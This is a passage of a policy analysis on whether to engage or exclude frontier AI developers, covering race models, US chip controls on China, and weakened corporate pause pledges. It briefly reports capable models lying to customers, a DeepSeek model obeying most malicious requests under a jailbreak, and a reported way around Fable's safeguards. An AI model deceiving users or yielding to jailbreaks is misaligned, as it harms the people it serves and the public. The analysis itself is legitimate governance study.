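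As long as the standards are voluntary, the choice between engaging and excluding developers also arises at home. Under the accord, Washington cannot penalize a developer that refuses embedded evaluators or breaks the accord's terms, but a ministry could make accepting evaluators and keeping to the accord conditions of its contracts. The ministry would then be excluding some developers again, but they would know what they had to do to win back its business, and evaluators could tell the ministry whether they had done it.

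## Whether exclusion hands the frontier to someone worse

A ministry that drops a developer can give the contract to a safer one, but it can't decide who leads the industry afterwards. That depends on where the developer's other customers, chips and staff go. Supporters of engagement fear that these will go to someone worse. A small calculation with invented numbers shows when that fear is justified.

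### How much the careful developer must gain

Suppose three developers are competing and only the eventual leader can cause a catastrophe. The careful developer would have a 5% chance of causing one if it led, the middling developer 10%, and the careless developer 20%. A government is considering whether to exclude the middling developer, which would reduce or eliminate that developer's chance of leading.

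Call s the share of that lost chance that passes to the careful developer. The rest, 1 − s, passes to the careless one. In the middling developer's hands, this chance of leading carried a risk of 10%. Afterwards it carries an average risk of 5s + 20(1 − s) per cent. Exclusion lowers the total risk only if the new figure is below 10, which requires

s > (20 − 10) / (20 − 5) = 2/3.

If the careful developer gets only half of the chance that the middling one loses, exclusion increases the risk, whether the middling developer loses one percentage point or its entire chance. For example, if the careful, middling and careless developers start with chances of 40%, 30% and 30%, the total risk is 11%. Shutting out the middling developer completely raises the risk to 11.75% if the other two split its chance equally, and lowers it to 9.5% if the careful developer gets it all.

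The required share depends on how the developers' risks compare. If the middling developer's risk were 15%, the careful one would need to gain only a third of the middling one's lost chance. Whichever developer gains, excluding the careless one lowers the risk and excluding the careful one raises it, so the fear of a worse replacement applies mainly to developers in the middle.

The calculation so far holds each developer's risk fixed, but exclusion could change it. People who refuse to deal with developers expect refusal to slow the whole race, while their opponents worry that it will make the remaining developers hurry. With the starting chances above, the required share would fall from 67% to about 40% if exclusion cut the remaining developers' risks by a tenth, and rise to about 89% if it raised them by a tenth. A modest effect on everyone's pace can therefore matter as much as which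 developers gain from the exclusion.

The AI Safety Index's ranking gives some idea of the likely replacements, though not their probabilities. Anthropic and Google would be best placed to gain if only OpenAI were excluded, and their safety grades are close to OpenAI's. The fear of a much worse replacement is more convincing if every safety-minded researcher refuses all three companies, because Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would then face weaker competition.

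Some choosers can also influence s. A researcher can leave one company for a safer one, and a customer can likewise move its spending. But a regulator that blocks a model usually leaves the model's users to choose a replacement, and they may prefer a more permissive one.

### When every developer is a source of danger

A developer in third place can also lose control of a model or release one that helps terrorists. If all three invented developers run dangerous systems and their chances of catastrophe are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80), or 31.6%.

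| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three developers carry on | 31.6% |
| The middling developer stops | 24.0% |
| The middling developer carries on without oversight, and its risk rises to 15% | 35.4% |
| The careful developer becomes perfectly safe | 28.0% |
| The careless developer's risk falls from 20% to 15% | 27.3% |

Stopping any developer now helps, as long as the others don't become more dangerous in response. But exclusion often won't stop a developer. An excluded developer may find other investors and customers, keep training models, and have less reason to let evaluators in. In this example, stopping the middling developer lowers the risk by 7.6 points, while losing oversight of it without stopping it raises the risk by 3.8 points. A government should therefore exclude it only if exclusion has a better than one in three chance of stopping it.

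The last two rows of the table compare ways of engaging. Modestly improving the careless developer does slightly more good than making the careful one perfect. Someone who believed only the leader mattered would probably put more effort into the developer most likely to lead.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this difference in 1983. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. He called this a "weakest link" problem. If several batteries defend a city against a single missile, the city is safe as long as one battery hits the missile, so protection depends on the "best shot".

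AI safety has elements of both. If one developer finds a reliable way to align powerful models and shares it, every developer can benefit, so losing that developer would do great harm even if the others improved a little. But if a model can help someone start a pandemic, one careless release may be enough to cause one, however careful the other developers are.

In an online debate over whether Western countries should merge their AI projects into one, a defender of keeping several projects suggested that "one apple saves the bunch", because a single responsible developer might share an alignment method, show by experiment that ordinary training produces models that seek power, or prove that safe practices can be profitable. A sceptic replied that sharing the method would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors. The sceptic also estimated the chance that each achievement, if it happened,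 would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, giving 75% for sharing the method, 30% for the experiment and 20% for the proof of profitability.

The defender also expected customers to prefer a model whose maker could show it was aligned. Both became less hopeful about this in 2025, when customers kept using very capable models that lied to them. The defender still thought the best developer would matter most for the next few years, but that the worst might matter more once AI could design weapons that could end the world. If so, improvements in models weaken the case for protecting a careful leader and strengthen the case for restraining the worst developers.

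### Models of the race

The calculations above treat each developer's carelessness as fixed, but competition may change it. *Racing to the Precipice*, an influential 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this effect. In the model, several teams each decide once how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the risk of disaster. Adding teams can make a disaster more likely, which gives some support to exclusion because excluding a developer removes a competitor.

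*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategies are most successful. In one case, skipping safety makes a developer 50% faster, and the prize for winning is very large and can be won soon. If the chance that unsafe development ends in disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers would all do better if they all developed safely, but the unsafe strategy spreads anyway. Below 33%, unsafe development is better in the model even for the developers as a group. That conclusion is hard to apply to frontier AI, because the model includes only the competitors' own gains and losses.

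The same line of research suggests that the choice of which developers to target matters. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated races in which a few developers had many more connections than the rest, and found much less unsafe behaviour than when all developers were equally connected. They suggest that governments could influence the whole field by intervening with a few developers, but they don't test this on real companies.

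The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Their model has four main parts:

- **Speed.** At every moment each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total progress it has made.
- **Safety.** The level of capability that the world can handle safely rises at a fixed speed, g, which is faster than a pause and slower than racing.
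- **Hazard.** There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the safe level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard is the rate at which disasters strike, and it can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
- **Profit.** A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

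If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β until a disaster occurs. If both pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at the slower rate of g(α − β), but they face no danger. Racing together adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth rate, so it is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is lower than this gain. Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh use the *effective hazard*, the constant rate that would make racing from the safe level worth as much as it is under the changing hazard.

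If a firm slows down while its rival races regardless, it loses growth of (1 − g)α and gets no compensating benefit from a slower rival. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only at a higher hazard. These two thresholds divide the possibilities into three regions. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms at the safe limit can't sustain pacing for ever |
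| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 per unit of its current profit if both pace, and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead would get 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival raced. Both firms would like to pace, but neither will start unless it expects the other to follow. A firm in this position could truthfully say that it wants to slow down but can't do so alone.

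The firms can avoid a race by agreeing to pace as long as both do, and to race forever if either stops pacing. In a more general version of the model, with a cap on the hazard, Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is possible exactly when, at every capability level the firms would reach, each would earn at least as much if both paced as if both raced.

When safety progresses faster, a much smaller danger is enough to make pacing worthwhile. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh treat g as fixed, but a developer that does a lot of safety research helps to determine it. Excluding that developer could therefore lower g and make its rivals more inclined to race.

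Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide its progress for a while before releasing it. Pacing fails when the hazard is very low, however short the delay, survives any delay when the hazard is high enough, and in between survives only if the delay is short. With g at 0.5, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of racing before its rival can react. They suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing progress sooner. A government that excludes a developer and loses its evaluators' access might therefore destroy the trust that pacing depends on, even if the developer never takes the lead.

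Armstrong and his co-authors had found that knowing more about rivals could make a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can't use what they learn to punish a rival that speeds up.

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are equally careful, so the model can't show whether exclusion puts a worse developer in front. It does show that a developer's behavior depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do, and exclusion can change those expectations. Assuming that firms care only about profit probably makes the model too pessimistic, since firms that also cared about other people's losses would pace themselves more readily.

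### An experiment on falling behind

A developer that loses chips or contracts may take more risks to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar situation with people recruited online. They analysed the choices of 338 players in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also paid more each round, whatever the other player did.

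Each race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

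The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate instead linked being ahead with more Unsafe play. So the experiment offers only weak evidence that an excluded developer would cut corners because it had fallen behind.

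The rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had chosen Unsafe. Even this effect narrowly missed significance in a second analysis. If real developers behave similarly, a careless developer does harm partly by making others careless, and excluding it would help the rest stay careful. But the players risked a few pounds of their own winnings, whereas an AI developer can endanger people outside the race.

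### What the United States withheld from China

The largest real exclusion of frontier developers is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* dates it to October 2022. A year later, Washington tightened the rules to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling China products that fell just below the limits. Washington also extended the rules to the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China. Other controls cover the equipment that Chinese companies need to make advanced chips themselves.

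President Trump relaxed the policy in December 2025 by allowing sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip but not its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the terms, which included checks on buyers, independent testing in the United States and a 25% tariff. A seller could also ship China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers. By May 2026, officials had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD.

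Very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by July, when the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler gave evidence to Congress (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the three months to 25 October. But China's government was helping to keep American chips out because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without explaining why.

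Chinese developers also found ways around the controls, so the exclusion was only partial for most of its history. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Other developers legally rented remote access to advanced chips in countries such as Singapore, where data centres could buy them without a licence. In November Washington began requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and two other countries, and restricted sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

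### How far behind China's developers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can afford, but its open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, so chips are not the only thing that separates developers.

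Other measures show larger gaps. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in cybersecurity ability. On a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a much smaller difference: the best Chinese models were 3% behind US models on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On the LiveBench test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. These percentages can't be converted into months, and a small difference near the top of one test can hide a larger difference in ability. Anthropic and OpenAI then released stronger models in November.

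Three to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the best public American and Chinese models. The gap between the best models inside companies may be larger, because the leading American developers have stronger models that they haven't released. Chinese developers may also be holding models back, and outsiders have little evidence about either country's unreleased models.

### Did the controls preserve a lead?

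Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have the talent, energy and data to compete, but not the computing power. It cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese developers have also called the chip shortage a main constraint. Anthropic attributes Chinese developers' success in staying close to the frontier partly to smuggled and rented chips, and partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one.

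Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but Chinese executives admit that chips are scarce, and they have less reason to exaggerate the controls' success. They may, however, hope that complaining will persuade Washington to relax the controls.

Graylin, who has worked in the American and Chinese technology industries for 35 years, draws the opposite conclusion in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He says the gap between the two countries fell from 12–14 months to about two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. He also thinks the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry and get more out of each chip, and that the United States loses a bargaining tool as China comes to depend less on American technology. He accepts that controls on chipmaking have had some effect in the near term, and that Chinese chips are still one or two generations behind.

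The fall in the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese developers might have caught up completely without the controls. The size of the fall is also uncertain. In April, around the time of Graylin's figures, the US standards agency NIST judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier.

His argument about independence is stronger. Beijing would hardly leave 600,000 powerful chips in Hong Kong if computing power were all it wanted, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's processors. But China was spending heavily on its own chips years before 2022, so the controls can only have sped up that effort. If Huawei's output is anywhere near 4% of Nvidia's, the domestic industry is also far from replacing what China lost.

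Events in late 2026 give Anthropic's view some further support. Z.ai reportedly delayed its releases after losing access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware suggests the gap could grow to nine months. But American developers had also become better at blocking distillation, so reduced access to chips may explain only part of any change. The November rules are too recent to have had much effect on models already on sale.

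### Who gained from excluding China

American companies kept the lead after the United States restricted chips, and the best of them have much better safety grades than the Chinese developers in the AI Safety Index, so the restrictions did not hand the frontier to someone worse. Anthropic cites a test by CAISI, the US government evaluator, in which a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In the invented example's terms, Washington excluded careless developers, which is the easy case. The result therefore gives little reassurance to anyone thinking of excluding a middling American company with careless rivals close behind.

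The controls did less to reduce dangers that depend on the least safe developer. The excluded developers now release models, often with open weights, that match the frontier of some months earlier. Exclusion delayed them, which helps if people use the extra time. In April Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, using the model, then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Attackers who wait for an equally capable open-weight model will find fewer of those bugs left.

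Anthropic also argues that a larger lead makes American developers safer, because when Chinese models are close behind, companies feel pressure to release products before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei's pacing proposals rest on a similar argument, that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. By Raschka's measure, the lead is barely longer than the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei proposes, so a single wait could use up almost all of it if Chinese developers kept moving at full speed.

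A longer lead might not produce more caution, however. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. Various evaluations have put China behind for the past year, yet Americans have kept describing it as catching up. If no lead is ever enough, exclusion can't bring about the slowdown that its supporters say it will make possible.

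Fudenberg and Koh think their model might also apply to the United States and China. In their pacing equilibrium, when one side is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the two pace together only once it has. A government determined to widen its lead will not accept that. If chip controls held Chinese developers to the speed of safety research, American developers could slow to the same speed and stay in front. The model doesn't cover this case because it gives both sides the same top speed.

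Exclusion could also create the determined rival it is meant to hold back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that an American race might end in defeat, war, or both countries losing control of their systems. Graylin compares the commercial side of the contest to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by working together but will each settle for a hare if they don't trust the other. This resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both sides would rather pace but will race if they expect the other to. If China's leaders are still undecided, controls that convince them the United States intends to win no matter what could persuade them to race, even as the controls slow Chinese developers down.

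## How stable a developer and its commitments are

A chooser who engages a developer usually gives something now and gets most of the return later. A government signs a contract this year in exchange for safety tests on next year's models, and an investor accepts a promise about models that nobody has built yet. By the time the developer has to keep its promise, it may have new managers or owners or different safety rules, or its government may have intervened. A developer's *regime* is the owners, managers, internal rules and government that control it. *Regime stability* is how likely the regime and the developer's commitments are to last as long as the chooser needs them.

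### How long a bargain has to last

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a rough idea of how much stability a bargain needs. Suppose a government agrees to buy a developer's models and share intelligence about threats, and the developer agrees to run expensive safety tests. Each year, each side either keeps the bargain or breaks it. With invented payoffs, the results for one year are:

| | Developer keeps the bargain | Developer breaks it |
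|---|---|---|
| **Government keeps the bargain** | 3 each | Government 0, developer 5 |
| **Government breaks it** | Government 5, developer 0 | 1 each |

In a single year, each side does better by breaking the bargain, whatever the other does. But suppose that each side cooperates until the other breaks the bargain, and then never cooperates again. Let w be the weight that a side gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. A side that always keeps the bargain gets 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A side that breaks it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the bargain pays at least as well if

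w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The weight w that a side gives next year's payoff depends on its patience and on whether the regime will still exist then. If the side values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, and the regime has a chance p of surviving each year, then w = 0.9p. The bargain holds only if w is at least 0.5, so p must be at least 0.5/0.9, or about 56%.

That requirement is hard to meet because both the government and the developer have to survive. If each has an independent 75% chance of lasting the year, the chance that both do is about 56%. Retaliation also has to be quick, so frequent inspection can make up for some instability. If the government takes two years to notice that the developer has stopped testing, the developer collects the payoff of 5 twice before it loses anything, and the required chance of survival rises to 79%.

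The regime must also be more stable if breaking the bargain is worth more. If breaking it were worth 9 instead of 5, the regime would need an 83% chance of surviving each year. If it were worth more than 21, the bargain would fail even if the regime were certain to survive. A developer that expects to win a permanent lead by skipping the tests may be in this position, in which case its promise would be unreliable however stable the developer was.

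### Stable but careless

Stability preserves a developer's faults as well as its promises, so "imperfect but stable" can be an argument for or against engagement. A customer can offer a stable developer contracts in exchange for better testing and expect it to keep the agreement. But if the developer's owners don't care about safety and nobody can remove them, every contract strengthens people who will still be in charge when the models are more dangerous. Turnover will often make a careful developer less safe and a careless one safer, because new managers tend to be closer to the industry's average than the ones they replace.

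It also matters which part of a developer's governance is stable. A buyer would ideally want lasting safety rules and a board that can dismiss managers for breaking them, rather than a founder who can't be dismissed and can rewrite the rules at will.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Published safety policies are the easiest part of a regime to check, because outsiders can compare one version with the next. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

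Anthropic's pledge was the best known. In the original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to protect them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes a later description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026.

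Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version dated July, instead separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. Of the industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if necessary in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

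- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, the situation supporters of engagement worry about most. For other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

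Williams and Freund point out that the old pledge had an escape clause, as did METR's original design for such policies. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause, but they also say that it gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

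### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) explained the February change by what it had learned since 2023. It had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold, and to use that moment to persuade governments and rivals to act. In biology, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so Anthropic can't show that the risk is low, but the tests aren't enough to show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

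Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety rules. It said some of the protections it had planned for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to provide. The think tank RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and considers it "currently not possible" to meet.

These reasons all involve competition. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. In June it added that a pause by one company would change who leads without starting the wider discussion it thinks is missing, as Dawn (2026) reported.

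The ambiguous tests are a good reason to doubt that any developer can run a precise system of thresholds, but a weaker reason to drop a promise to pause, since a cautious company could promise to pause whenever it can't show that the risk is low. The argument about competitors is relevant to that promise, but Anthropic released itself from the pledge because it expected rivals to behave badly, and it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

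Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also promised a public list of safety goals and regular reports on overall risk, which cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would have been so expensive. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it won't keep. Anthropic's remaining promises are probably more reliable for anyone making a deal with it, but they cover less.

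Those promises can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Its board approves each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the company's directors. Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Some changes add oversight, such as one in April that let the trust request outside review of risk reports. Other changes reduce it, such as one in July to who can see the fully unredacted reports. All staff with regular clearance could see them before, but Anthropic now has to show them to at least 200 employees.

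Some of the changes came just as a rule was about to matter. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to stop, and put that standard into effect the same month. It has also redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold just because progress would be far slower without AI, as long as the overall pace is steady. Anthropic's explanation, that the threshold has been hard to define, is plausible. But given METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's development has sped up, the exact wording may soon determine what the company has to do.

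### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In April 2025, OpenAI made its release rule depend partly on what rivals had released. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the new rule, it said it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

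The clause is narrower than that summary. OpenAI said that before relaxing its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also committed the company to having sufficient safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level, regardless of its release plans. That commitment became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023, as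 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

Google DeepMind had promised less to begin with. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, if the available safeguards weren't enough for a model, the company's response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The institute's reviewers think Google has since effectively voided its pause commitments. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), release depends on "the appropriate governance function" finding the remaining risk acceptable, and the institute could not identify who would make that decision. Google had previously said only that it might pause, so the change didn't remove a guarantee. Google also extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and some internal use.

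Meta's 2025 framework called for the company to stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. Under the April 2026 replacement, the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The institute's reviewers concluded that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments too.

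Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in July that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. More encouragingly, two companies that had weakened their pledges to pause later paused some work without waiting for their rivals. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November Anthropic postponed the training of its next model.

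The pledges' wording was therefore a poor guide to what the companies would do. But each company chose the length and terms of its own pause, after serious security incidents and under heavy public scrutiny. A government that wants a pause under less favourable conditions would need a contract or a law.

### Seven months of the safety ranking

A developer's conduct can also change before a contract expires. The Future of Life Institute's two most recent rankings, published in December 2025 and July 2026, give some idea of how quickly.

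| Developer | Winter 2025 score | Winter rank | Summer 2026 score | Summer rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 2.28 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 2.01 | 3 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 5 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 6 | 1.32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 7 | 0.47 | 8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 8 | 0.87 | 6 |
| Mistral | Not graded | – | 0.33 | 9 |

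The top three barely moved, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A customer who chose xAI over Meta in December because of the ranking would have had to switch in July. However, only 0.07 points separated the two companies in December, so that customer had very little reason to prefer xAI.

Some of the changes in grades come from changes in disclosure. xAI completed the Future of Life Institute's survey for the winter edition but not for the summer one, while Meta did the reverse. xAI's grades fell most in information sharing, from C to D, and governance, from D to F, both of which depend heavily on what a company reveals. Its grade for current harms was an F both times.

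The measure also changed, because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and only six reviewers served on both panels. In the summer, reviewers were still assessing xAI's August 2025 framework, yet the company's grade for safety frameworks fell from D+ to D. Some of Meta's rise looks more substantial, because it published a fuller framework and its grade in that domain rose from D+ to C-. But its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-.

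Because the top of the ranking is stable, a sudden reordering is unlikely to undermine a long contract with Anthropic or OpenAI. Stability matters more in the middle of the ranking, where a better developer can become a worse one within a few months.

### Changes of control at xAI and OpenAI

xAI has changed hands twice since Elon Musk founded it in 2023. It merged with his social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. By that spring, all eleven of the people who had founded xAI with him had left.

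Musk nevertheless controlled xAI throughout. An agreement he personally supported could have survived both transactions, but one that depended on a particular safety researcher or co-founder probably wouldn't have. Because xAI's owner has stayed while its staff keep changing, it is an unpromising place to try to improve a low-ranked developer from inside.

Observers disagreed in 2026 about whether xAI was still close to the frontier, and estimates of its lag ranged from three to seven months. If it gave up on frontier models, a more competent developer could use its enormous data centres to move faster, so even the decline of a careless company might speed up the race.

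OpenAI has had the same chief executive since 2019, apart from a few days in November 2023, but it has changed its structure repeatedly. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board and about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%.

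Critics disliked the new structure, though the institute's reviewers considered it better than an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety, but a board committee on safety and security can reverse management's decisions. How much protection this gives depends on the directors. The planned sale of shares to the public will add new owners. In October 2026, OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, removing some of the people outsiders might have counted on to hold it to its commitments.

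At Meta, by contrast, a change of leadership seems to have helped. The institute's reviewers noticed that the company then began to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. Someone who had engaged Meta hoping for better managers would have been right, though another change could undo the improvement.

### Washington's reversals

A government can prevent a developer from keeping a bargain it intends to keep. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Earlier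 that month, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit their strongest models for government testing.

Officials acted after a company they trusted reported a way around Fable's safeguards. CNN learned that the company was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*). Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the method had revealed only minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Anthropic also objected that officials had not followed a transparent process set out in law.

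The government reversed itself within three weeks. It first let around 100 American organisations use Mythos again (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026), then lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Outsiders can't tell whether officials had overreacted or Anthropic had fixed a real problem, because the government published little of its evidence.

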